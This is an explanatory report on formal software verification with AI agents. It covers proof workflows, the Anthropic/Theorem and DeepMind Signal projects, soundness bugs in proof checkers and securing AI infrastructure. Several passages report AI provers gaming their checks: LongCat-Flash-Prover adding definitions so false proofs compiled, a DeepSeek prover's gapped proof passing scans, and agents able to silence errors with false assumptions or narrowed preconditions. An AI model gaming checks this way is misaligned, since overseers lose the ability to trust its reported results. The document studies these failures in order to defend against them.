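Formal models of processors usually describe the result of an instruction but not how long it takes. Cryptographers try to write code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets, but Bhargavan warns that a compiler can turn it into code that branches on a secret. Researchers have proved resistance to timing attacks for Jasmin programs, which are so close to machine code that the compiler has little freedom to change them. Microsoft instead tests SymCrypt's compiled code for known leaks. Neither method covers every side channel. For example, a proof about timing doesn't rule out leaks through the chip's power use, which an attacker with physical access may be able to measure.

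Formal models also normally assume that memory keeps its contents until a program changes them. Rowhammer attacks break this assumption. The attacker's program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program. A kernel with a valid integrity proof can block every forbidden write and still not prevent this, because the attacker never writes to the neighbouring rows.

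Hardware manuals also leave some behavior undefined. The formal model can allow any result in those cases, so that the proof holds whatever the chip does, or a precondition can exclude them. Ho and colleagues use a precondition for instructions that only some processors have, and they trust SymCrypt's unverified C code to detect which of those instructions are present. Neither approach helps if a design error or physical damage makes the chip depart from its manual, so engineers have to test the hardware for those faults.

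## Producing the proofs with AI agents

Once a team has a specification and a formal model of its code, it can leave most of the proof to AI agents. An agent writes part of a proof, runs the proof checker, reads the result and tries again. People decide what to prove, and they step in when a choice would change what the theorem means.

### The working loop

Most useful theorems are too large to prove in one attempt, so an agent first splits the goal into lemmas. Suppose a program decompresses a file into a buffer with room for n bytes. The file consists of instructions such as "write 4 copies of the letter A". One counter, *written*, tracks the bytes used, and another, *left*, tracks the bytes still free. For each instruction, the program checks that the number of copies is no larger than *left*, writes the copies, adds their number to *written* and subtracts it from *left*. We want to prove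 that the program never writes past the end of the buffer.

The agent needs an invariant, a fact that stays true after every instruction, and three lemmas about it:

1. The invariant is true at the start.
2. If it is true before an instruction, it is true afterwards.
3. If it is true and the program's check succeeds, the copies fit in the buffer.

An agent might first try the invariant that *left* is never larger than n. It can prove the first two lemmas, but the third fails, and the solver may return a counterexample in which n = 10, written = 8, left = 5 and the next instruction is to write 4 copies. The check succeeds because 4 is less than 5, yet the last two copies would land outside the buffer. The program can never reach this state, because after it has used 8 places *left* is 2. So the code is fine, but the invariant is too weak. The agent replaces it with

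> written + left = n

and can now prove all three lemmas. If c copies pass the check, then c ≤ left, so written + c ≤ n and the copies fit. Afterwards one counter is larger by c and the other smaller by c, so the sum is still n.

Now suppose the file format has a second instruction, which skips one place, and the programmer forgot to check that a place is free. The second lemma fails when left = 0. This time the program can reach the bad state, because a file can fill the buffer exactly and then skip. Subtracting 1 from 0 makes a 64-bit counter wrap around to 2^64 − 1, and the program will then accept almost any number of copies. The theorem is false, so no invariant can make the proof succeed, and the agent should report a bug. A fuzz test would find the bug only if it filled the buffer exactly, skipped, and then wrote again.

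How quickly an agent recovers from a failed proof attempt depends on what the tool returns. The remaining goal from a proof assistant usually gives the agent more useful information than a solver's timeout, but a proof assistant also requires the agent to supply more of the steps itself.

Several agents can work in parallel once they have agreed on the lemma statements. Lean and Rocq accept a placeholder where a proof is missing, so one agent can use a lemma while another is still proving it. The final check has to confirm that no placeholders remain.

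Agents can also retry many times. Suppose an agent proves a lemma in one attempt out of five, and its attempts are independent. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 98.8%. A project with 100 such lemmas would still have only a 31% chance of proving them all. With 40 attempts per lemma, that chance rises to almost 99%. Real agents do worse than this calculation suggests, because an AI model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason, and no number of attempts will prove a false lemma.

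Retrying is safe only if the checker rejects every invalid proof and the agent cannot alter the theorem. An agent that keeps retrying against a weak test may eventually get a wrong program past it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) therefore treats the agent as an unreliable producer of code and never lets it judge its own work. The agent writes security software in SPARK, and four kinds of automatic check determine whether it is accepted. The strongest is a proof by GNATprove, the SPARK verifier, which uses the solvers CVC5 and Z3. It is followed by published test cases with known answers, attempts to communicate with independent programs such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH, and a check for running times that depend on secrets.

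The weaker checks are necessary because they catch errors the proof cannot. For example, an agent might misread a standard and put the bytes of a number in the wrong order, in both the specification and the code. The proof would succeed, but the program would fail as soon as it exchanged data with OpenSSL.

Agents can keep working on a hard lemma by themselves, since a wrong proof will fail the proof check. People should see any request to add an assumption or narrow a precondition, and any counterexample that might show intended behaviour.

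### What the benchmarks show

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models 12,504 specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Each language had its own set of tasks, so the languages alone may not explain the whole gap. But the order is expected, because Dafny's solver finds many proofs by itself. On an older Dafny test, where the AI only adds missing annotations to an existing program, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

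Results in Lean have since caught up on tasks of this size. Verina, released in 2025, is a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. At its release, the best general-purpose AI model proved fewer than one task in twenty at the first attempt. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* now reports a score of 100% for the company's own agent and 96.8% for Harmonic's agent, Aristotle. Part of this rise comes from letting agents read the checker's errors and retry, which gives them a large advantage over an AI model with one attempt.

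Logical Intelligence also reports results on 100 tasks from real software projects. Aleph proved 94%, Aristotle 69% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 65%. The company sells Aleph, and Google has since released Gemini 4, so the ranking is little help in choosing a system now. Still, the scores suggest that AI systems can usually prove a single well-stated theorem about real code.

None of these benchmarks tests agents on a whole project, where they must find thousands of lemmas that fit together and the specification may turn out to be wrong halfway through. Two projects from autumn 2026 are better evidence of how agents handle work of that kind.

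### Anthropic and Theorem: 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the broader of the two, the joint work with Theorem on no-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzz-tests open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

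The teams avoided much of the difficulty of writing specifications by starting from these fuzz tests. A fuzz test includes a short function, its entry point, which takes an input and passes it to the library. For a decompression library it might look like this:

```
fuzz_test(data, size):
    out = new buffer of 1,000,000 bytes
    decompress(data, size, out, 1,000,000)
    free(out)
```

Claude turned such tests into formal statements about all inputs at once. In simplified form, each statement is

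> for every input d: if size(d) < 64 MB, then fuzz_test(d) exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks the programmer wrote into the code).

This was a sensible specification because people had already written the fuzz tests, and almost everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash. The no-crash property is fairly weak, but some fuzz tests also assert stronger properties, such as that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A proof that such an assertion never fails covers the stronger property too.

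The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. A RISC-V program stores a byte in memory with an instruction such as

```
sb a1, 0(a0)
```

which puts the lowest byte of register a1 at the address in register a0. The proof must show that whenever the program reaches this instruction, a0 holds an address that the program may write to. That depends on everything the program did to a0 beforehand. The proof must also record that the instruction changed one byte of memory and left the rest alone, because later steps rely on this.

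This level of detail helps explain why Claude's proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 750,000 for each of the 239 entry points. The hand-made seL4 proof had 200,000 lines in total. Reading Claude's proofs at one line a second without a break would take almost six years, but nobody has to read them because Rocq checked them.

RBC-Ukraine describes several bugs that the work exposed. In one decompressor, a counter could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory, much like the skip instruction above. An image decoder failed only when the input was about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory was in use. Fuzzers rarely try inputs that large because they get better results from running many small ones quickly. Another library could read outside its permitted range if a program performed operations on open files in a particular order. Claude also found a vulnerability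 in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let someone get around a restriction on loading files. It repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

The bugs are persuasive evidence that the proofs involved real work on the libraries, since years of fuzzing had missed them. But 239 counts only successes, so it isn't a success rate. OSS-Fuzz covers more than 1,000 projects, and the libraries Claude completed proofs for may be easier than the rest.

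The formal model of the machine also limits the result. It covers programs that run in a single thread and are statically linked, so the program file contains a copy of all the library code it uses. It also models how Linux responds when the program asks for memory or opens a file. Anthropic expects better AI models and the reuse of earlier proofs to make the work much cheaper, which would matter most for libraries that change often.

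### AlphaProof Code: Signal's library

Google DeepMind verified far less code but proved much more about it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of AI agents verified security properties of libsignal, the library that implements the messaging app Signal's protocol.

The protocol begins with a handshake called PQXDH. Each user leaves public keys on a server so others can start a conversation while the user is offline. The sender combines these with new keys of their own to compute a secret that the recipient can also compute. One input to this secret comes from an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

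After the handshake, a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys. A simplified version shows why. From the current key k₀, the phone computes a message key and a new current key:

> message key = A(k₀), k₁ = B(k₀)

A and B are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The phone uses the message key once and deletes it along with k₀. Someone who later steals k₅ can compute k₆ and every later key, but not k₄. This protection of earlier messages is called forward secrecy.

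The thief can still read later messages until the two phones exchange fresh random secrets and mix them into the chain. After that, a thief who no longer has access to either phone can't work out the new keys. Libnanews' *Signal* points out that this recovery, called post-compromise security, doesn't help while the thief can still read secrets from the phone.

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties. They also proved the secrecy of the handshake and that nobody else can pass off a message as coming from one of the two users (authentication).

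According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers first set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications, proving lemmas and coordinating the other agents. The agents, which ran on Google's AI model Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote Lean definitions of how memory and Linux processes behave and of the instructions in AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design that most phones use. Researchers and agents then drafted the specifications for libsignal. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

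The proofs have two parts. About 1.2 million lines of Lean show that the protocol, as specified, has the security properties. Another 5.3 million show that the compiled program meets the specifications. The second part is much longer because, like Claude's proofs, it has to follow individual machine instructions.

The summary of Google's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a total of "over three million lines", but the technical paper gives about 6.5 million, which matches the sum of the two parts.

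The prover agents worked without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker approved it against the specification people had agreed to. This rule prevents an agent from proving an easier theorem and presenting it as the original. The trusted base includes about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of machine instructions, which is 0.4% of the length of the proofs but still a lot to read carefully. Agents also reviewed the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to inspect.

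Chaudhuri and colleagues report that they spent most of their effort in the four-week project on specifications, because once proofs are easy to produce, "the hard question is what to prove". They also found that writing specifications against real code was "a stress test for the literature". Published analyses of a protocol can omit details considered unimportant, but a proof about the program must account for what the program actually does.

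### Two kinds of security proof

The Signal results combine two methods, and press reports rarely distinguish them.

A computational proof allows the attacker to be any algorithm that runs in a realistic amount of time. It shows that an attacker who broke the protocol could also break one of the underlying cryptographic schemes. Such a proof often ends in a bound of roughly this form:

> chance of breaking the protocol ≤ chance of breaking the key exchange + chance of breaking the key derivation + chance of breaking the cipher

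If each chance on the right is below 2^−100, the chance of breaking the protocol is below 3 × 2^−100. The proof does not establish that the three chances are that small. Cryptographers believe they are because many people have tried and failed to break the schemes.

A symbolic proof treats each cryptographic operation as perfect. The attacker can intercept, alter and recombine messages, but can decrypt them only with the right key. This is less realistic, because real schemes can fail partially or with a small probability, but it makes some questions easier. For example, to represent a quantum computer, one can add a rule that lets the attacker recover the private key from the public key for any older type of key pair.

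According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers, while a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum attacker. The evidence about quantum computers is therefore narrower and relies on a more idealised picture of cryptography. Libnanews adds that, according to Signal's PQXDH specification, authentication between the two users still depends on the older type of cryptography. An attacker with a large quantum computer could therefore impersonate a user, but recording messages today, before such a computer exists, would not help them do so.

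The researchers tested their method by putting two old, previously fixed bugs back into the program. The agents produced machine-checked proofs that each buggy version violated a symbolic security theorem. This is a stronger result than UA.News reports. It says the protocol "could not be formally verified" with the bugs present, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough to find a proof. The test was small, though, and covered only two bugs that the researchers already knew about.

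Verifying parts of libsignal revealed no new vulnerabilities in them. This is less surprising than it would be for an old C library, because Signal's developers wrote libsignal in Rust and earlier teams had already verified some of it.

### Breadth against strength

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | One small test program built with libsignal |
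| Property | Exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Secrecy and authenticity of messages, forward secrecy, post-compromise security |
| Inputs and use | Inputs under 64 MB, one thread | One-to-one conversations, without key generation |
| Machine | RISC-V with a formal model of Linux | AArch64 with a formal model of Linux processes |
| Proof | About 180 million lines, checked by Rocq | About 6.5 million lines, checked by Lean |
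| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | Published protocol and expert review |
| Extra assumptions | The fuzz tests call the library in a realistic way | The cryptographic routines work as stated and are hard to break |

DeepMind's theorem covers much more of what people want from the software, since a messaging program that never crashes could still send every message unencrypted. But Anthropic's approach is easier to repeat, because thousands of fuzz tests already exist and a person doesn't need to be a cryptographer to understand the no-crash property. DeepMind's result required experts who knew precisely what secure messaging means. For an old library that reads untrusted files, a no-crash proof is probably the better proof to start with.

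Because both teams proved facts about compiled programs, they trust formal models of the processor and of Linux instead of a compiler. DeepMind's team also trusts the low-level cryptographic routines. According to Libnanews, the proofs represent these routines by contracts, which state what each routine should do, and by assumptions about how hard each one is to break. A faulty routine could therefore invalidate the result without contradicting any proof. The bug in Cryspen's library that caused decryption failures in Signal shows that such faults occur.

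Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Signal can benefit from the proofs without replacing anything, which avoids the problem that held back miTLS.

### What a user may now believe

If Claude verified an entry point in one of the 123 libraries, you can expect the RISC-V program that Anthropic and Theorem analysed to exit normally on every input under 64 MB. This assumes that the program runs in one thread and that the processor and Linux behave like their formal models.

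Your program probably differs from this in several ways. Most servers and laptops use Intel, AMD or ARM processors, and many compression and image libraries contain separate hand-written code for those processors, which a RISC-V version leaves out. You may also call functions that the fuzz test never calls, or call the same ones differently. In the example above, the test always passes the correct size for the output buffer. If your program passes a size of a million bytes for a 1,000-byte buffer, the theorem doesn't apply, and the library may well overwrite other memory. The theorem also doesn't show that the output is correct, except where the test asserts it.

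For a typical user, the proof is strong evidence that few memory errors remain in the parts of the shared source code that the test reaches. Turning off other protections because of it would be a mistake. Users benefit most directly from installing the version with Claude's repairs, which removes bugs that attackers could otherwise find.

Suppose two Signal users exchange one-to-one messages through the program that DeepMind analysed, they generated their keys properly, each has the other's genuine identity key, and the cryptographic routines meet their contracts. Then an attacker with ordinary computers who controls the network has no realistic way to read or forge their messages. If the attacker steals one phone's current keys, earlier messages stay secret as long as the phone has deleted the old keys and does not store the messages. Later messages become secret again once the attacker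 loses access and the phones exchange fresh secrets. In the symbolic model, someone who records the handshake now and obtains a quantum computer later cannot recover the handshake's secret.

Several news reports claim more than this. Tom's Hardware calls the result a "complete formal proof" of Signal's encryption code, but the proof doesn't cover all of libsignal. ETV Bharat's headline extends it to WhatsApp, which also uses the Signal protocol, but a proof about a program built from Signal's library doesn't cover WhatsApp's own app. ETV Bharat also says the proof goes down to the exact code running on devices. EconoTimes more accurately reports that the researchers verified a small command-line program linked with libsignal. The Signal app on an iPhone or Android phone contains much of the same source code, but Signal compiles that code separately and combines it with the rest of the app.

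The proof excludes key generation, which could matter in practice. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty change to the Debian version of Linux left OpenSSL with only about 32,000 possible keys of each common type, so attackers could try them all. If a phone had a similar fault, attackers could read its messages even if the rest of the protocol worked correctly. The proof also can't protect someone whose phone contains spyware, which can read messages from the screen.

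### Repairing proofs when code or tools change

Signal's engineers already maintain and extend proofs about part of their code as part of their normal work. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes these proofs, which cover the core of SPQR, the part of the Triple Ratchet that resists quantum computers. The proofs run automatically whenever someone changes the code, and they report an error if the change breaks an invariant and might make the program stop unexpectedly.

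Proofs about machine code are harder to keep up to date. A new compiler version may choose different instructions or registers even when the source code hasn't changed, and the old proof then no longer applies to the program being shipped. In the Signal project, the 1.2 million lines about the protocol should remain valid after such a change, but agents would have to redo some of the 5.3 million lines about the compiled program. This may be acceptable if rerunning the agents is cheap. A team that releases new versions every week should find out the cost before it promises customers that every release is verified.

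AdaCore's SPARK tools offer a good setting for looking at repair more closely, because they split a proof into many small obligations and report which ones fail. Suppose a SPARK program adds up the bytes of a network packet:

```
total = 0
for i from 1 to length:
    total = total + packet[i]
```

The variable *total* is a 16-bit number, so it can hold at most 65,535. A precondition limits packets to 256 bytes. No byte is larger than 255, so after i bytes *total* is at most 255 × i. The programmer gives this bound as the loop invariant, and GNATprove can then prove that *total* never exceeds 256 × 255 = 65,280.

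A year later, another programmer raises the limit to 512 bytes. The largest possible sum is now 130,560, and GNATprove reports that the addition might overflow. An agent could make this message disappear in at least three ways.

It could make *total* a 32-bit number, which is the right repair if the rest of the program can accept the larger type.

It could put the old limit of 256 bytes back into the precondition. The proof of this function then succeeds, but it depends on every caller sending packets that are short enough. GNATprove will flag a verified caller that sends 300 bytes, but nothing will catch an unverified one before the program runs.

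The agent could also add *pragma Assume*, a SPARK command, to make GNATprove accept without proof that *total* stays below 65,536. Engineers need this command for facts about the outside world that no tool can derive from the code. Here the assumption is false, and the overflow remains in the program.

A team should let agents add loop invariants and assertions, because GNATprove checks both, but require a person to approve new assumptions and changes to preconditions or postconditions. A script can enforce most of this by comparing the annotations before and after an agent's repair.

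Upgrading the tools causes a different kind of failure. A new version of a solver may be faster on most obligations but time out on a few that the old version could prove. Neither the program nor its specification has changed, so the theorem is still true. Sometimes a second solver can prove the obligation immediately, which is one advantage of using both CVC5 and Z3. Otherwise, the agent can add an intermediate assertion.

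This kind of repair suits agents particularly well because the correct result is known in advance, a mistake only produces another error message, and few engineers enjoy the work. The team can also keep using the old version of the tools until the agents finish, so the program always has a valid proof.

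## Checking proofs written by an untrusted AI

Kleppmann's argument that an AI's invented proof steps do no harm depends on the checker rejecting all of them. He is confident it will because the checker is a small, verified program, which makes it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker".

This argument works well for honest mistakes, because an AI that gets a step wrong is unlikely to hit a flaw in the checker. It is weaker when developers train an AI to get proofs accepted. Suppose one attempt in a million exploits a flaw. A person writing proofs by hand would probably never come across it, but a training run with ten million attempts would hit it about ten times. Each time, the training would make the AI more likely to repeat the exploit, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

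The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit the system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

### Missing steps and added axioms

An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. Lean has three standard axioms, and a proof can add more. If an agent adds the axiom that no network packet is longer than 256 bytes, its theorem holds only where that is true. Lean also records an unfinished proof as an axiom, so a reviewer can find both added axioms and unfinished proofs by listing the axioms behind a theorem. The blue double tick beside a theorem in Lean's editor doesn't rule out either problem, because it appears even if a lemma the theorem depends on has no proof.

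Searching the text for placeholders is not enough either. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an AI model trained to write Lean proofs, attempted a problem from the 1997 Putnam mathematics competition. Its output looked like a complete proof by induction, compiled, and passed a scan for placeholders, but the induction step was missing. The list of axioms the proof relied on revealed the gap. Lean's kernel, the small proof checker at its core, had worked correctly. The fault was in the surrounding software, which accepted the proof because it compiled.

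### Escape hatches

Some tools let users switch off part of the checking. ACL2 has trust tags, which engineers use to connect it to ordinary Lisp programs. The user is responsible for anything under such a tag, and can use one to make ACL2 accept that 1 + 1 = 3. The SPARK command *pragma Assume* carries a similar risk.

Native evaluation is the main way to bypass the kernel's checks in Lean. Normally the kernel checks a calculation by following its logical definition. With native evaluation, Lean runs the compiled program instead and adds the answer as an axiom. This is much faster, but the compiler becomes part of the trusted base.

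Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean prove a contradiction. The security company, working with GPT-5.6, found a text-handling function whose compiled version returned a whole string where its logical definition returned an empty one. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean could also prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug was not in Lean's kernel, and the axiom list showed the extra axiom the proof relied on. Lean's developers fixed a related memory-safety problem in about three hours and the mismatch between the two versions of the function within five days.

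Banning native evaluation entirely would hamper software verification, because *bv_decide*, a popular Lean tactic for fixed-width numbers, relies on it. The Lean Language Reference describes such uses as generally trustworthy when they are wrapped in an honest tactic. However, an external checker cannot repeat the calculation because it has no access to Lean's compiler. A team has to decide in advance whether to allow native evaluation for particular tactics or accept slower proofs.

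### Notation, and code that runs during checking

Lean users can define their own notation and write metaprograms, which are programs that generate proofs and definitions. Both are useful, but both can make a theorem appear to mean something it doesn't. If a file redefines ≤ so that it holds between any two numbers, every list counts as in order and every function counts as a sorting function. A metaprogram can also add a theorem to Lean's records without having the kernel check it.

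*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes the clearest documented case of an AI exploiting this kind of freedom. During training, the developers checked that each file compiled and that the target theorem had not changed, but the AI could edit everything else in the file. It learned to cheat by adding commands and definitions. At step 100, 1,003 of its 1,024 proofs compiled. The developers then added a check on the structure of the file and resumed training from step 80, which largely stopped the cheating. At step 96 of the new run, only 715 proofs compiled, so the model that cheated had the higher score on the original measure.

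Metaprograms are ordinary programs that run while Lean builds a proof. A malicious one can take over the computer, and after that no check run on that machine can be trusted. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for a fast checking service, warns that the service trusts the Lean environment and that metaprogramming can make invalid proofs look valid. It refers users with untrusted code to slower tools that run proofs in isolation.

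All of these flaws are in the larger tool. The kernel may work correctly but receive the wrong statement or none, or an attacker may change its answer.

### Soundness bugs in checkers

Proof-checking kernels also have bugs. Lean's official kernel is written in C++ and, contrary to Kleppmann's general description of kernels, is not verified. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) announces a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A metaprogram could exploit the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat.

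A more serious bug came to light three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains how both Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted the same false proof. The official kernel never inspected one of the expressions in certain definitions, so the proof could put anything there. It used an expression that nanoda inspected but wrongly accepted because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI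 had seen the nanoda report.

Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after they received a reduced version of the proof. They then looked for similar problems, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists several more soundness fixes. One fixed another kernel bug that could still occur when the checker received the proof as exported data.

Other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. At one count, Agda's public issue tracker had 74 closed and 9 open issues labelled "false", the label for proofs of a contradiction. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a reply to the Collatz case, acknowledges soundness bugs in Isabelle too. Bug counts partly reflect how hard people look. In 2026, a formal methods researcher applied an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to five popular tools and reported confirmed soundness bugs in z3, Rocq, Kani (a verifier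 for Rust) and Verus, but none in ACL2. The researcher gave only a brief, informal report and didn't specify where in each tool the bugs were. Finding none in ACL2 doesn't show that it is safe, since one search may miss bugs and trust tags remain available.

### Soundness bugs in solvers

Solvers such as z3 are much larger than a typical kernel because they contain many search methods. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in another solver could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs. A verifier that accepts a solver's answers without checking them cannot detect such a bug.

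One remedy is to make the solver produce a certificate, a list of steps that a small program can check. Suppose the solver reports that no choice of true or false for a and b satisfies these three conditions:

1. a or b
2. (not a) or b
3. not b

Its certificate could have two steps. The first is that conditions 1 and 2 together imply b, whether a is true or false. The second is that b contradicts condition 3. The solver may have searched many possibilities before it found these steps, but the checker only has to confirm that each one follows.

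In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote verified checkers for several types of certificate. One is as fast as the fastest unverified checker for its format. With these checkers, using Verus to verify the Rust packages in the study no longer required trusting z3. A bug in z3 could still make a proof fail, but it could no longer cause a false proof to be accepted. According to the paper, the ordinary code that protects the specifications is weaker than the checkers.

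### An acceptance procedure

Lean now includes a tool called comparator for judging proofs from an untrusted party. Rute (2025) had argued on Lean's discussion forum for a tool of this type, in which one party writes the theorem and an untrusted agent supplies the proof. For the sorting function from the first section, a team could proceed as follows:

1. People write a challenge file where the AI can't change it. They define "sorted" and "permutation" and state that, for every list l, f(l) is sorted and is a permutation of l. They leave f and the proof blank.
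2. The AI submits a solution file with the same theorem, its own f and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof as data. Everything after this happens outside the sandbox, beyond the reach of any metaprogram in the solution.
4. Comparator compares the theorem with the approved one, including every definition it depends on. If the AI has redefined "sorted" to include all lists, the solution fails here, even though the theorem looks the same on the page.
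5. Comparator lists the axioms and rejects the solution if it uses any that the team did not permit.
6. The kernel checks the exported proof.

For important software, the team should also use comparator's "paranoid" option, which runs several independently written kernels. It shouldn't assume this happens automatically, because the sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, has the second kernel turned off.

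A second check can be quick. Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, times each one on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. In November 2026, the official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time and the fastest checker took about one. The arena also tested 36 entries, some of them variants of each other, on 97 invalid proofs, which cover only the tricks that someone has thought to include. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The other 27, including the official kernel and nanoda, accepted none, though some gave no verdict on a few.

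Mathematicians already rely on this kind of cross-checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The article argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another written in a different language, but that depends on whether the second was developed independently. The checker lean4lean is written in Lean rather than C++, but it had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because its developer had ported that part of the code. If two checkers each had a 5% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that both did would be only 0.25% with independent flaws, but could be close to 5% if one checker copied the other. Lean also ships with two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron, which bring it closer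 to Kleppmann's description.

Comparator cannot check whether the approved theorem is the right one, so a weak specification passes all six steps. The steps would also have missed the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The procedure also relies on Lean's logic, the sandbox and comparator's own code.

### Fragile or repairable?

Some specialists conclude that proof assistants are not robust against an adversary, because the designers of these tools aimed for convenience, assumed that users wanted valid proofs, and gave them a lot of power over the system. As AI systems get better at finding bugs, an AI under pressure to produce a proof has more ways to get a false one accepted. The Collatz case supports this view, since a single proof got past two separately written kernels.

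Others reply that the weaknesses remain because little effort went into fixing them, since until recently almost nobody submitted hostile proofs. The evidence fits this view better. Isolation, axiom lists and comparison with an approved statement deal with most of the failures in the larger tool. The July kernel bugs were programming errors in the checker, and the logic was sound. The current version of nanoda rejects the Collatz disproof, so an up-to-date second checker would have caught it.

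If the team keeps the exported proofs, it can also run them through each corrected kernel to find out whether any theorem it had already accepted depended on the bug. This takes only computer time, whereas someone has to repeat the work when a human reviewer turns out to have been careless.

A proof check is therefore still among the strongest signals available for training an AI or accepting its code, ahead of tests or an AI reviewer's opinion. But this applies only to the whole checking procedure, run with current versions of the tools. An agent that only has to make a file compile faces a much weaker check.

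### Bounties and public vulnerability numbers

The researcher who reported the bugs in z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus wants funders to pay bounties for soundness bugs in popular proof tools. Such claims are unusually easy to judge, because the claimant submits a proof of a contradiction and the current checker either accepts or rejects it. Maintainers of ordinary software, such as curl, have to investigate whether each report describes a real vulnerability. The rules would have to exclude proofs that use a permitted escape hatch, and organisers should expect duplicates, because people using the same AI models tend to find the same bugs. Funding for repairs also matters. After the Collatz case, the non-profit that develops Lean promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent checkers, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

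The same researcher proposes that soundness bugs receive CVE numbers, the identifiers used to track known security vulnerabilities. A company that accepts AI-written code based on a proof needs to know when its checker is out of date. The version of nanoda that accepted the Collatz disproof was a week old, so a company that hadn't heard about the fix would have had no reason to replace it. The usual severity ratings may fit soundness bugs badly, though, because a soundness bug doesn't by itself let anyone into a computer.

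## Verifying the infrastructure that AI systems run on

AI companies need secure infrastructure for two main reasons. First, they have to stop thieves from copying their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce every answer. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a 2024 RAND report that its chief executive co-wrote, lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. Second, AI companies have to stop their own agents from breaking into other people's systems. They usually run agents in a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network connections an agent can reach. Engineers can verify much of this infrastructure without proving anything about the AI model itself.

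### Security Level 5

In the RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for AI companies. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Security staff from several AI companies contributed to this draft standard, which is meant to let laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

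An SL5 laboratory would have no connection to the internet. It would keep its weights in isolated groups of machines called weight enclaves, which would run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave each enclave. Experiments written by AI models would run on separate, confined machines. Two authorised people would have to be present whenever anyone was in a room with the hardware, and shielded racks would block radio emissions that a spy could use to reconstruct data.

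The draft's guidance never requires formal verification. The closest it comes is a suggestion that laboratories run only GPU programs "verified to not exfiltrate data", and it doesn't specify that verification means a proof. (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computation for AI models.) The omission is partly deliberate, because this version covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips, and leaves defences aimed specifically at misaligned AI models to later versions.

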